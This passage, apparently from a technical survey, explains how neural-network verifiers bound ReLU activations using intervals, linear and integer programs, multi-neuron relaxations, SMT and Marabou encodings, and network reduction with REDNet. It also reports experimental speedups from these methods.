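These constraints force $y = z$ when $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) notes that if $\delta$ may also take fractional values, combining the last two inequalities gives back the upper line of the triangle. The false maximum of $e$ requires both switches to take the fractional value 0.75.

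If the switches must be whole numbers, there are four cases. If $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both active, their sum is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. Therefore $e \leq 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so the neuron is always inactive and only the four patterns that occur are left.

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) omits unnecessary switches by using the fact that optimisation pushes each ReLU's output in one direction. When the solver minimises $e$, it pushes $h_3$ and $h_4$ down until they meet the two lower lines of their triangles, which are the ReLU itself. The relaxed answer, −2.5, is therefore exact, and only the maximisation needs switches. In general, a ReLU in the layer just before the neuron needs a switch for maximising if its weight is positive and for minimising if its weight is negative. This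 halves the total number of switches for that layer across the two problems. Xu and colleagues proved that no similar saving is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier avoids this limit by treating each layer in turn as the last one.

The signs of the weights also affect the maximum number of cases. If ten unstable ReLUs all have positive weights, the maximisation has up to 1,024 cases and the minimisation has one. If five of the weights are positive and five are negative, each problem has at most 32 cases.

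Grimstad and Andersson compared intervals, linear programs and integer programs on ten randomly initialised networks with 50 hidden neurons. Their average measure of the distance between bounds was 3.66 for intervals, 1.94 for linear programs and 1.26 for exact integer programs. Badilla and colleagues found much smaller differences between linear and integer programs on 96 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers, the linear-programming bound was twice as large as the integer one. The relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer, so exact bounds can improve most on linear-programming bounds in the later layers of deep networks, where they are also hardest to compute.

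Both optimisation methods can include limits on the network's output as well as its inputs, but the resulting bounds may then hold only for queries with the same limits. When Grimstad and Andersson narrowed the permitted output from [−1, 1] to exactly 0, the linear-programming figure fell only from 1.94 to 1.91. The bounds tightened much only with the integer programs that kept every layer exact, including the layers after the neuron.

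### How the work grows

The table below compares the methods for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. In the linear-propagation row, the lower slope is 0 for $h_3$ and $h_4$.

| Method | Range of $c$ | Range of $e$ | Patterns left | Growth of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | −12.5 to 12.5 | −12.5 to 12.5 | 64 | Proportional to $Ln^2$ |
| Interval arithmetic | −3.5 to 4.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | 16 | Proportional to $Ln^2$ |
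| Linear bound propagation | 0.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 | 8 | Proportional to $L^2n^3$ |
| LP relaxation | 0.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 | 8 | $2Ln$ linear programs |
| Exact integer variables | 0.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | 4 | $2Ln$ integer programs |

Interval arithmetic uses each weight twice, once for each bound. Back-substitution multiplies whole weight matrices together and starts again from every layer. For an ACAS Xu network, interval arithmetic takes about 25,000 multiplications, while one round of linear propagation takes about 2.6 million. Graphics processors compute these matrix products very quickly, but α-CROWN repeats the back-substitution each time it adjusts the slopes.

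The optimisation methods have to solve up to 500 problems for the same network, and the problems get larger with depth. The problems for the sixth layer contain all 250 neurons from the first five, so in the worst case an integer program has $2^{250}$ cases. Doubling the width of a network doubles the number of integer programs but can square the number of cases in each one. A time limit keeps the computation manageable, and the best bound the solver has proved when it stops is still valid, even if it is not the tightest.

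An analysis can use the methods in sequence, passing on only the neurons that remain unstable. In the example, interval arithmetic shows that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are stable and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ do switch, since first-layer ranges are exact. Linear propagation then shows that $c$ is stable, which leaves whether $e$ can be positive. There is no need to compute the minimum of $e$, because $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ gives $e = -2.5$, which already rules out "always active". One integer program with two switches is therefore enough, whereas applying the exact method to both second-layer neurons from the start would have required four integer programs. Badilla and colleagues suggest a similar mixture by depth, with the naive bound in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs at the end.

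### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle for $h_3$ takes no account of $h_4$, and that is why the linear program overestimates $e$. Let $z_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_4 = x_1 - x_2$. Each ranges from −2 to 2, which allows any point in a square. The pairs that actual inputs produce fill only the diamond $|z_3| + |z_4| \leq 2$, which has half the square's area. The sum of the two upper lines has to cover every point in the square, including $(2, 2)$, which no input produces:

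$$h_3 + h_4 \leq \tfrac{1}{2}(z_3 + z_4) + 2.$$

If the inequality only has to hold on the diamond, its constant can be reduced from 2 to 1. Since $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_3 + z_4) = x_1$, the new inequality becomes $h_3 + h_4 \leq x_1 + 1 \leq 2$. This gives $e \leq -0.5$, which is the exact answer, and the final linear program needs no integer variables.

An inequality that links several ReLUs in this way is a multi-neuron constraint. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) generates these constraints for many overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons. For each group of $k$ neurons, it encloses the possible pre-activations in a shape with up to $3^k - 1$ faces, which is 26 for a group of three and 242 for a group of five. It then splits that shape wherever a ReLU switches and computes a convex region that covers all the pieces. One of the paper's two-neuron illustrations uses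 the same diamond with one corner cut off. A layer of 50 neurons contains 19,600 groups of three, so the method selects only some of them. On ReLU networks, it verified up to 14% more images than earlier work. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* later used these constraints inside a branch-and-bound search.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. After running DeepPoly, their analysis scores each unstable neuron by the average width of the estimated output range when the neuron is fixed on and when it is fixed off. It then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. For $d$ neurons there are $3^d - 2d - 1$ combinations of signs, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The analysis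 bounds each combination separately for every on/off case of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest bound, so that the constraint holds in every case.

For $h_3$ and $h_4$, one of these combinations is $h_3 + h_4 - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_3 + z_4)$. It equals $x_1$ when both neurons are active, $x_2$ when only $h_3$ is, $-x_2$ when only $h_4$ is, and $-x_1$ when neither is. Its maximum is 1 in every case, and this constant determines $e$.

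Shmuel and Katz added this analysis to Marabou, the SMT-based successor to Reluplex, and ran it once before the search. With a limit of 14,100 seconds per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries about handwritten digits when the analysis generated joint constraints for a few chosen unstable neurons, 94 when it generated them for nearly all the unstable neurons, and 202 with DeepPoly alone. Many easy queries, however, ran faster with DeepPoly alone.

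The advantage varied widely between networks. One network with eight layers of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, accounted for 65 of the 99 additional solutions. On a network that combined ReLU, sign and maximum functions, both versions solved 18 of 36 queries. None of the six test networks used only ordinary ReLUs, so it is uncertain how much such networks would benefit.

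Another approach relaxes one ReLU at a time but takes all of its inputs into account, whereas the triangle depends only on the total pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) derives the tightest convex region for a ReLU in terms of its separate inputs, when those inputs lie in a box. This also determines the range of $e$. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $h_3 \leq 1 + x_2$ and $h_4 \leq 1 - x_2$, so $h_3 + h_4 \leq 2$. A full list of such inequalities can double in length with each additional input, but the paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms. Tsay and colleagues instead divide the inputs into a few groups, which makes the description smaller but less tight.

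Which inputs a method considers together can matter more than how many unstable neurons it groups. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) examines a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Grouping unstable neurons doesn't help, because the network has only one. Including the stable neuron that carries $x_2$ adds the missing constraint, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \leq 1 - x_2$, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

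Recent work has extended joint constraints to inputs that lie in a Euclidean ball, as when a query limits the total size of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Separate ranges for each neuron are especially loose here, because the corners of a box around a ball in $n$ dimensions are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A 2025 method called SDP-CROWN added an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the box's. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the true region, and an untilted ellipsoid then has to be much larger to contain it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and also optimises the slopes of the bounding lines to fit it. On five image classifiers trained without special limits on their sensitivity, this method raised the share of images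 verified by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

A relaxation cannot always replace the search, however many neurons it covers. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest convex relaxation of each complete layer can miss the true bound by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the first layer's possible outputs $(u_1, u_2)$ include $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but not the midpoint $(1, 1)$. Any convex region containing both points must also contain the midpoint. If the later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation allows 0. The problem remains when a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them.

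Splitting into cases removes the false midpoint, so a complete verifier still needs some form of search. Mao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case over the order of splits, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each subproblem takes more computation to bound, so the total time may not be shorter.

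## How the facts are written into a solver

Activity facts and pre-activation bounds can be written into a solver either by replacing the ReLU's constraint with a simpler one or by keeping the constraint and adding the fact alongside it. The two methods often have the same effect on the search, but they can differ in how much work each step takes and in what goes wrong if a fact is false.

### SMT formulas

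Katz and colleagues used one line per ReLU when they tested general-purpose SMT solvers. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, operators come first and `ite` means "if-then-else". For a neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $y$, the line is:

```
(assert (= y (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

If the neuron is always active, a shorter line can replace it:

```
(assert (= y z))
```

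For an always-inactive neuron, the replacement is `(assert (= y 0))`. Either line removes the choice between cases.

The alternative is to keep the original line and assert a bound beside it:

```
(assert (>= z 0))
```

The if-then-else condition is now true from the start, so the solver can pick the first case by simple deduction. For an inactive neuron, asserting `(<= z 0)` still allows $z$ to be 0, which would make the condition true. Both cases then give $y = 0$, but the solver may check them separately. Replacing the line avoids this, as does asserting the strict bound `(< z 0)` if the analysis has proved it.

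### Switches in a MILP

The usual MILP encoding is the one from the exact range calculation, with a switch $\delta$ for each ReLU and the pre-activation bounds as constants:

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\delta, \quad y \leq z - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) proved that this encoding is exact. For each value of the binary variable, two constraints fix the output, and the remaining upper bound has no effect because $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$.

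If $l \geq 0$, the modeler can set $\delta$ to 1, which leaves only $y = z$. If $u \leq 0$, setting $\delta$ to 0 leaves $y = 0$. The number of free switches then equals the number of unstable neurons, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes. In one digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, which was trained to resist small perturbations, only about 312 of the 48,064 ReLUs were unstable for an average image.

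A good bound can fix the switch $\delta$ even if nobody removes it from the encoding. If $l = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $y \leq z - (1 - \delta)$. Since $y \geq z$, this forces $\delta$ to be 1, even in the LP relaxation. A larger lower bound, such as 5, would not tighten this neuron's encoding, because $y = z$ is already exact. Tjeng and colleagues therefore stop refining a neuron's bounds once they have proved it stable.

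For a neuron that stays unstable, tighter bounds shrink the relaxation's triangle. The triangle's area is $-lu/2$, and at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0, it allows outputs up to $-lu/(u-l)$. If the bounds are −1 and 3, raising the lower one to −0.5 halves the area and reduces that maximum output from 0.75 to about 0.43, but the neuron still needs its switch.

The bounds $l$ and $u$ are constants in the constraints, so Grimstad and Andersson compute them once before the search and store them for later problems. They leave any further tightening within branches to the solver.

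### Why very large constants are slow

A user without bounds can use $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is larger than any value the pre-activation could take. This "big-M" encoding is still exact, because a constraint containing $M$ doesn't restrict the output when the switch makes its $M$ term nonzero. But Badilla and colleagues point out that excessively large bounds can slow the solver, because MILP methods depend on a strong LP relaxation.

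The relaxation lets the switch take fractional values, and the upper line of the triangle becomes

$$y \leq \frac{z + M}{2}.$$

At $z = 0$, the output can therefore be as large as $M/2$. In the six-ReLU example network, the norm-based bound for the first layer gives $M = 5$. Using it for all four first-layer neurons raises the relaxed maximum of $e$ from 0.5 to 3.5, although the true maximum is −0.5. The relaxed range of $c$ becomes −2 to 2.5, although $c$ is always 0.5. With $M = 1{,}000$, the relaxed maximum of $e$ is 998.5. Such a relaxation rules out almost nothing until the solver fixes the relevant switches, so the solver has to branch more often.

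Tjeng and colleagues tested a much milder change on a digit classifier, replacing each neuron's $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ was the larger of $-l$ and $u$. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the average number of search nodes from 1.9 to 1,279. With the symmetric bounds, 3% of queries timed out, whereas none had with the original bounds. Computing the bounds took 4,465 seconds instead of 3.44, probably because loose constants in early layers weakened the bounds in later ones.

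In their 2017 comparison of Reluplex and Gurobi, Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with "a very large positive constant" and two linked switches per ReLU. This encoding may partly explain why Gurobi failed on the five queries that required splitting, which casts some doubt on the comparison. Gurobi can tighten some constants itself, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On a different task, finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier err, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, but the Reluplex times came from another group's paper.

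Very large constants can also cause wrong answers, because solvers use rounded arithmetic. By default, Gurobi accepts a switch value within 0.00001 of a whole number. If $M$ is a million, a switch at 0.00001 counts as "off" but still allows an output of 10.

Indicator constraints state directly that $y \leq 0$ if $\delta = 0$ and $y \leq z$ if $\delta = 1$, so they need no explicit constants. However, according to Grimstad and Andersson, these formulations tend to produce problems that are very hard even for the best solvers.

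### Bound deduction in Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex stores a lower and an upper bound for every variable, with separate variables for a ReLU's pre-activation and its output. Supplying a fact about one neuron means changing one of these bounds. A positive lower bound on either variable fixes the neuron as active, and a negative upper bound on the pre-activation fixes it as inactive.

A new bound can lead to others, in earlier layers as well as later ones. In the example network, $e = h_3 + h_4 - 2.5$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ each lie between 0 and 2. Suppose the solver tries the case in which the last neuron is active, so $e \geq 0$:

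1. Rearranging the equation gives $h_3 = e + 2.5 - h_4$, which is at least $0 + 2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. The output $h_3$ is positive, so that neuron is active.
2. The same reasoning shows that the neuron with output $h_4$ is active.
3. Both outputs now equal their pre-activations, so $e = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) - 2.5 = 2x_1 - 2.5$, which is at most −0.5.
4. This contradicts $e \geq 0$, so the last neuron must be inactive.

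The solver has ruled out the active case without splitting on $h_3$ or $h_4$. If an analysis had supplied the fact that this neuron is inactive, the solver would have avoided one split and a few additions. The exact method needed an integer program with two switches to obtain the same fact.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds a variable $a = y - z$ for each ReLU, which is zero when the neuron is active and $-z$ when it is inactive. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists eight rules that Marabou uses to derive bounds on $z$, $y$ and $a$ from one another. For example, a positive lower bound on $y$ sets the upper bound of $a$ to zero, and a positive lower bound on $a$ sets the upper bound of $y$ to zero. An upper bound of 2 on $a$ means that $z$ is at least −2.

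The extra variable $a$, defined by $y = z + a$, also makes splitting simpler. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which choosing the active case adds the equation $y = z$. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) instead represents the two cases as $a \leq 0$ and $y \leq 0$, so a split changes only stored bounds. An activity fact from outside the solver can also be written as one of these bounds. The equation $y = z + a$ is redundant, since it only defines $a$, but it saves the solver from adding equations during the search.

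Marabou already does much of what an external analysis might do. Before the search, it repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints, and a better data structure in version 2.0 made this about 60 times faster. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) reports that Marabou also had symbolic propagation and a preprocessing pass that applied slower methods progressively, and later gained DeepPoly.

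More deduction does not always help. Amir and colleagues tested Marabou on 500 queries about a network that used sign functions instead of ReLUs. With all their improvements on, it solved 458. It did slightly better with either the preliminary linear programs or the symbolic propagation turned off. On queries with no counterexample, though, the full version solved one more than either reduced version.

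External facts also affect what a proof certificate covers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of Marabou that records each bound derived from a ReLU as a lemma, together with the rule it used and a proof of the earlier bounds, so that a separate program can check the whole argument. When an external bound is part of the query, the certificate shows only that the property holds if that bound is true, so someone has to check the bound separately.

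### Candidates for splitting in branch and bound

The simplest way to supply a fact to a branch-and-bound verifier is to overwrite a neuron's stored pre-activation bound whenever the new one is tighter. If the new bound makes the neuron stable, the verifier, which splits only unstable neurons, no longer has to split it. The neuron's two bounding lines also merge into one, $y = z$ or $y = 0$, so it adds no error to the bounds on later neurons or on the output.

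One fact can remove several candidates. Suppose a loose analysis of the example network gives the second neuron a pre-activation range of −1 to 4 instead of 0 to 4. Its upper line is then $0.8(z_2 + 1)$, where $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2$. Substituting this into $c = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ gives

$$c \geq (x_1 + x_2 + 3) - 0.8(x_1 + x_2 + 3) - 0.5 = 0.2(x_1 + x_2) + 0.1 \geq -0.3.$$

Both the second neuron and $c$ now appear unstable, although neither ever switches. If we supply the fact that the second neuron is always active, its output becomes exactly $z_2$. The inputs then cancel, $c$ is 0.5, and neither neuron is listed as unstable any longer.

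*PREMAP* (2024) notes that tightening bounds can make an unstable neuron stable but never the reverse, and that the linear bounds built from them also become tighter. Whether the linear bounds do tighten depends on how the tool chooses the lower line. If a pre-activation lies between −1 and 0.9, DeepPoly uses a lower line with slope 0, so the ReLU output $y$ is at least 0. If a new fact raises the pre-activation's lower bound to −0.8, DeepPoly switches to slope 1, and the lower bound on $y$ falls to −0.8. For a safety margin of $y + 0.5$, the lower bound then drops from 0.5 to −0.3, and the tool can no longer prove the property without splitting. Tools that optimise the slope can set it back to 0.

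### Replacing a constraint or adding one

Replacing a stable neuron's ReLU constraints with simpler ones makes the problem smaller. In a MILP, an always-active neuron needs no binary variable, only a linear equation that the solver can substitute into the next layer. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes or merges stable neurons in the network itself.

A false fact added beside the ReLU can only hide counterexamples, but a false fact that replaces the ReLU can also create them. If an analysis wrongly reports that $\max(0, 2x + 1)$ is always active for $x$ between −2 and 1, and $y = z$ alone replaces the ReLU, the solver can report an impossible output such as −3 at $x = -2$. Running the real network on that input would expose the mistake. Keeping $y \geq 0$ beside the equation prevents false counterexamples of this kind, but the solver can still miss real ones.

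Adding a bound on a single variable takes almost no extra work, since the solver already stores bounds for each variable. In Reluplex, a constraint that links several variables takes more work because it adds a variable and a row to the table of equations, and the solver has to process that row throughout the rest of the search.

*Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) describes one such constraint, which Serra and Ramalingam proposed in 2020. If a neuron after the first hidden layer has a bias of zero or less, it can be active only when at least one earlier neuron with a positive weight into it is active. In terms of the switches,

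$$\delta_i \leq \sum_{j:\, w_{ij} > 0} \delta_j.$$

This constraint depends only on the signs of the weights and the bias. For the last neuron in the example network, it becomes $\delta_e \leq \delta_3 + \delta_4$. The LP relaxation overestimates $e$ at a point where $\delta_3$ and $\delta_4$ are both 0.75. Their sum is 1.5, and $\delta_e$ is never above 1, so the constraint does not exclude that point, and the linear program still returns the same false maximum.

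Even constraints that do tighten the relaxation can take more time than they save. Dividing each neuron's inputs into groups, as Tsay and colleagues do, tightens the standard encoding but adds variables and constraints. They counted how many problems Gurobi solved within an hour:

| Problem | Standard encoding | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, handwritten digits, first convolutional network, perturbation 0.075 | 30 | 52 | 42 |
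| Verification, colour images, second convolutional network, perturbation 0.007 | 80 | 95 | 68 |
| Verification, colour images, second convolutional network, perturbation 0.010 | 40 | 72 | 35 |
| Finding the most damaging perturbation, colour images, two layers of 100 neurons | 62 | 69 | 85 |

Using two groups always beat the standard encoding here, while using four did worse than the standard encoding in the second and third rows but best in the last. Tsay and colleagues suggest that easy problems need few branches and so benefit more from small linear programs, while harder problems can benefit from larger ones. A solver can also add constraints at only some of the search nodes. Tsay and colleagues cite Botoeva and colleagues, who found the best balance when they added such constraints at fewer than 0.025% of the nodes.

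## Experiments with facts computed before the search

The most direct way to measure the value of a fact is to run the same solver on the same queries with and without facts from a separate analysis. In such tests since 2017, the gains have ranged from none to about a hundredfold. Much of that variation seems to come from how much the solver could already derive without the added facts and whether the property was true.

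### The first tests

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, a verifier that tightens the bounds on neuron values before it searches. Planet computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, uses them to build a triangle relaxation of every ReLU, and adds the conditions for a counterexample. It then uses linear programming to minimise and maximise each neuron's value. The new bounds give smaller triangles, so Planet repeats the process until the bounds barely change. Because the linear programs include the conditions for a counterexample, the bounds are valid only for that query.

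Planet has its own search, but Ehlers also gave the finished linear constraints to two general-purpose solvers, the SMT solver Yices and the MILP solver Gurobi. The test network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. It had 21 ReLUs and a layer of max-pooling nodes, each of which passes on the largest of four inputs. For 100 example situations, Ehlers used bisection to find how far the six inputs could change before the prediction changed. The bisection produced 500 queries.

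The limit was one hour per query, and the reported times include computing the constraints. Both solvers were too slow for practical use without the constraints and much faster with them. With the constraints, Gurobi was faster than Planet on most queries. This suggests that the constraints mattered more than Planet's specialised search, although Gurobi is also a far more polished program than the free linear-programming library inside Planet. Ehlers shows the times only as a graph, so there is no average speedup to compare with later work. The constraints also included triangles for unstable neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speedup came from stable neurons.

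Ehlers also tried the harder task of finding an image that a digit classifier would score at least 35 higher as a 2 than as any other digit. Neither Planet nor Gurobi with the constraints found such an image, or proved that none existed, within four hours.

Yang and colleagues ran a simpler test two years later. They computed pre-activation bounds with interval arithmetic and symbolic propagation, and gave them to Reluplex. Their 25 queries tested five perturbation sizes at each of five input points on one ACAS Xu network. Reluplex took 32,992 seconds in total without the bounds and 5,076 seconds with them, a 6.5-fold speedup. Computing the bounds took less than a second per query, so including that time would hardly change the result.

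Two queries account for two thirds of the time saved. The time for one fell from 14,301 seconds to 2,002, and for the other from 6,513 to 141. Two other queries became slower, from 39 seconds to 45 and from 5 to 7.

The answer to one query also changed. Reluplex found a counterexample after 1,236 seconds without the bounds, but with them it reported after 442 seconds that none existed. An implied constraint cannot change the correct answer, so at least one of the two runs was wrong. Yang and colleagues mention that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, which can cause such errors, but they do not discuss this query. Leaving the query out raises the overall speedup from 6.5 times to 6.9 times.

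### True properties gain more than false ones

On the 19 queries where both runs proved the property, Reluplex's total time fell from about 31,600 seconds to 4,500. On the five where both runs found a counterexample, it fell from 184 seconds to 105, and one query accounted for the whole improvement.

Two other groups found the same pattern with different tools. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) treat a neural network as an ordinary C program. They write the input region as `assume` statements, which make the checker ignore any run that breaks the stated conditions, and the property as an `assert` statement. This lets them use invariant inference, a standard technique for finding conditions that are true every time a program reaches a given line.

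The inference itself is interval arithmetic. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, starts from the input region and computes a range for every variable in the program. Each range then goes into the code as another `assume` statement. If a neuron's pre-activation `z` always lies between 1 and 3, for example, the extra line is:

```
assume(z >= 1 && z <= 3);
```

A program called ESBMC translates the annotated code into an SMT formula and passes it to Yices.

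Sena and colleagues tested this on two very small networks. One has seven hidden neurons and identifies iris species, and the other has 14 and recognises vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images. With three levels of numerical precision, there were 156 queries. Runs had no time limit, but some in the wider study exhausted the computer's 128 gigabytes of memory. Frama-C's ranges made ESBMC up to a hundred times faster on properties that held, but gave no improvement on those that did not. ESBMC's own interval analysis had almost no effect, which Sena and colleagues attribute to its handling only integer variables.

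These results are weaker evidence about ReLUs than the size of the gain might suggest. The two networks use smooth activation functions, which ESBMC reads from lookup tables, so no neuron was active or inactive in the ReLU sense. The reported times are also for running ESBMC and appear to leave out Frama-C's analysis.

ESBMC can also use the SMT solver, while it is still translating the program, to check whether each if-condition could be true in some executions and false in others. For a ReLU, this amounts to an exact test of stability. This option did not reduce the total time. Sena and colleagues believe that finding and storing the facts took more time than the facts saved.

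*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) tested Marabou on ACAS Xu, on networks that help an aircraft taxi, and on digit classifiers. A preliminary step tried to fix each ReLU as active or inactive within a time limit. Used alone, this step improved Marabou's performance only on queries with no counterexample. The version that solved the most queries combined this step with a better rule for choosing which case of a ReLU to try first.

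A likely reason for the pattern is that the solver must rule out every case to prove a property, so each case that a fact removes saves work. To refute a property, the solver needs only one input that violates it. It may find one quickly without any facts, and a fact that changes the search order can just as easily delay finding one as speed it up.

### Facts about one image and facts about every image

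Tjeng and colleagues tested their MILP verifier by removing one feature at a time. The verifier tightens bounds progressively, using interval arithmetic first and linear programming only for neurons that are still unstable. It computes a neuron's upper bound before its lower bound, and skips the second computation if the upper bound is zero or less, because the neuron must then be inactive.

The test network was a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist small perturbations. For each test image, the verifier had up to 1,200 seconds of solving time to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could change the label. The table shows averages per image, with times in seconds.

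| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Linear programming from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Bounds that hold for every possible image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |

Progressive tightening halved the total time, and the search was no larger than with linear programming from the start. The last row of the table shows the results for bounds that cover every possible image. These bounds are safe to use for a single image but much looser than bounds computed for that image. On this network, using them made solving about 700 times slower and the whole process 16 times slower. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds needed to compute these reusable bounds, but this is done only once and adds less than half a second per image over a test set of 10,000.

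With the local bounds, Gurobi settled more than 95% of the images without branching. Computing the bounds took 98% of the total time.

The number of stable neurons depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a network that had the same architecture but was trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes). It averaged 546 unstable neurons per image, compared with 121 in the first network, and verification took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5.

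Across different architectures, however, the number of unstable neurons can be a misleading guide to verification time. A large residual network (one with connections that skip layers) had 1,906 unstable neurons on average and took 15 seconds per image, while a network with a single hidden layer had only 298 and took 312 seconds. This may be partly because bounds can also prove that a label never gets the highest score, which lets the solver ignore it. The verifier eliminated about seven of the ten labels this way for the residual network and none for the smaller one.

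### How REDNet removes stable neurons

To use facts in these experiments, researchers had to add them to a particular solver's input or change the solver itself. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* instead presents REDNet, a tool that builds the facts into a smaller network. Any verifier that can read the new network benefits from the facts, even if it has no way to accept them separately.

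The paper's example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Five hidden ReLUs, here called $r_1$ to $r_5$, feed two outputs:

$$y_1 = r_1 - r_2 + r_3 + r_4 - r_5, \qquad y_2 = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5.$$

CROWN shows that $r_1$ is always inactive and that $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ are always active. Only $r_5$ is unstable. REDNet then rewrites the network:

1. It deletes $r_1$, which always equals zero.
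2. It replaces $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ with their pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the inputs. Collecting the terms gives $y_1 = (x_1 - x_2 + 1) - r_5$ and $y_2 = (3x_1 + x_2 + 7) + r_5$.
3. These formulas connect the outputs directly to the inputs, which would change the network's layered structure. To preserve it, REDNet creates one new hidden neuron for each expression in brackets.
4. The second expression ranges from 3 to 11, so passing it through a ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first ranges from −1 to 3, and a ReLU would cut off its negative values. REDNet therefore adds 1 to it before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards.

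The new neurons are $m_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 2)$ and $m_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 + 7)$, and the outputs become

$$y_1 = m_1 - r_5 - 1, \qquad y_2 = m_2 + r_5.$$

The network now has three hidden neurons instead of five, and gives the same outputs for every input in the region.

The same method works for any number of always-active neurons. Suppose that $k$ of them receive the values $v$ from the previous layer and feed $n$ neurons in the next. If $W_1$ and $b_1$ are the weights and biases going into the active neurons, and $W_2$ contains the weights coming out, their combined contribution to the next layer is

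$$W_2(W_1 v + b_1) = (W_2 W_1)v + W_2 b_1.$$

This is a list of $n$ numbers, so $n$ new neurons can replace all $k$ old ones. The replacement makes the layer smaller only if $k$ is larger than $n$, so REDNet starts with the last hidden layer, which usually feeds only about ten outputs, and works backwards.

Layers near the output shrink the most. For example, suppose that every hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 300 are always inactive, 600 always active and 100 unstable. If the network has ten outputs, the last hidden layer shrinks to 110 neurons, the 100 unstable ones and ten merged ones. The layer before it now feeds 110 neurons, so it shrinks to 210, and the one before that to 310.

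Some connections in residual networks skip layers, so REDNet first rewrites these networks as a simple sequence of layers. To carry a value past a ReLU unchanged, it adds a constant large enough to keep the value from being negative, then subtracts the constant afterwards. It saves the result as a fully connected network in ONNX, a standard file format that most verifiers can read.

### What REDNet saved

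The experiments used 12 image classifiers with 1,536 to 286,820 ReLUs each. The 359 queries, about 30 per network, tested whether small changes to an image could change its label. The experiments excluded queries with a known counterexample, so the results apply mainly to the kind of query that tends to benefit most.

The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average and 95 times fewer in the best case. The largest network shrank from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200, while the smallest shrank only from 1,536 to 992. The reduction took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the network.

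The researchers then ran three verifiers on the original and reduced networks. The speedups below are averages over the networks for which there were times on the original version to compare.

| Verifier | Time limit per query | Average speedup | Verified on original networks | Verified on reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 300 seconds | 1.52 | 335 | 346 |
| PRIMA | 2,000 seconds | 1.99 | 61 | 98 |
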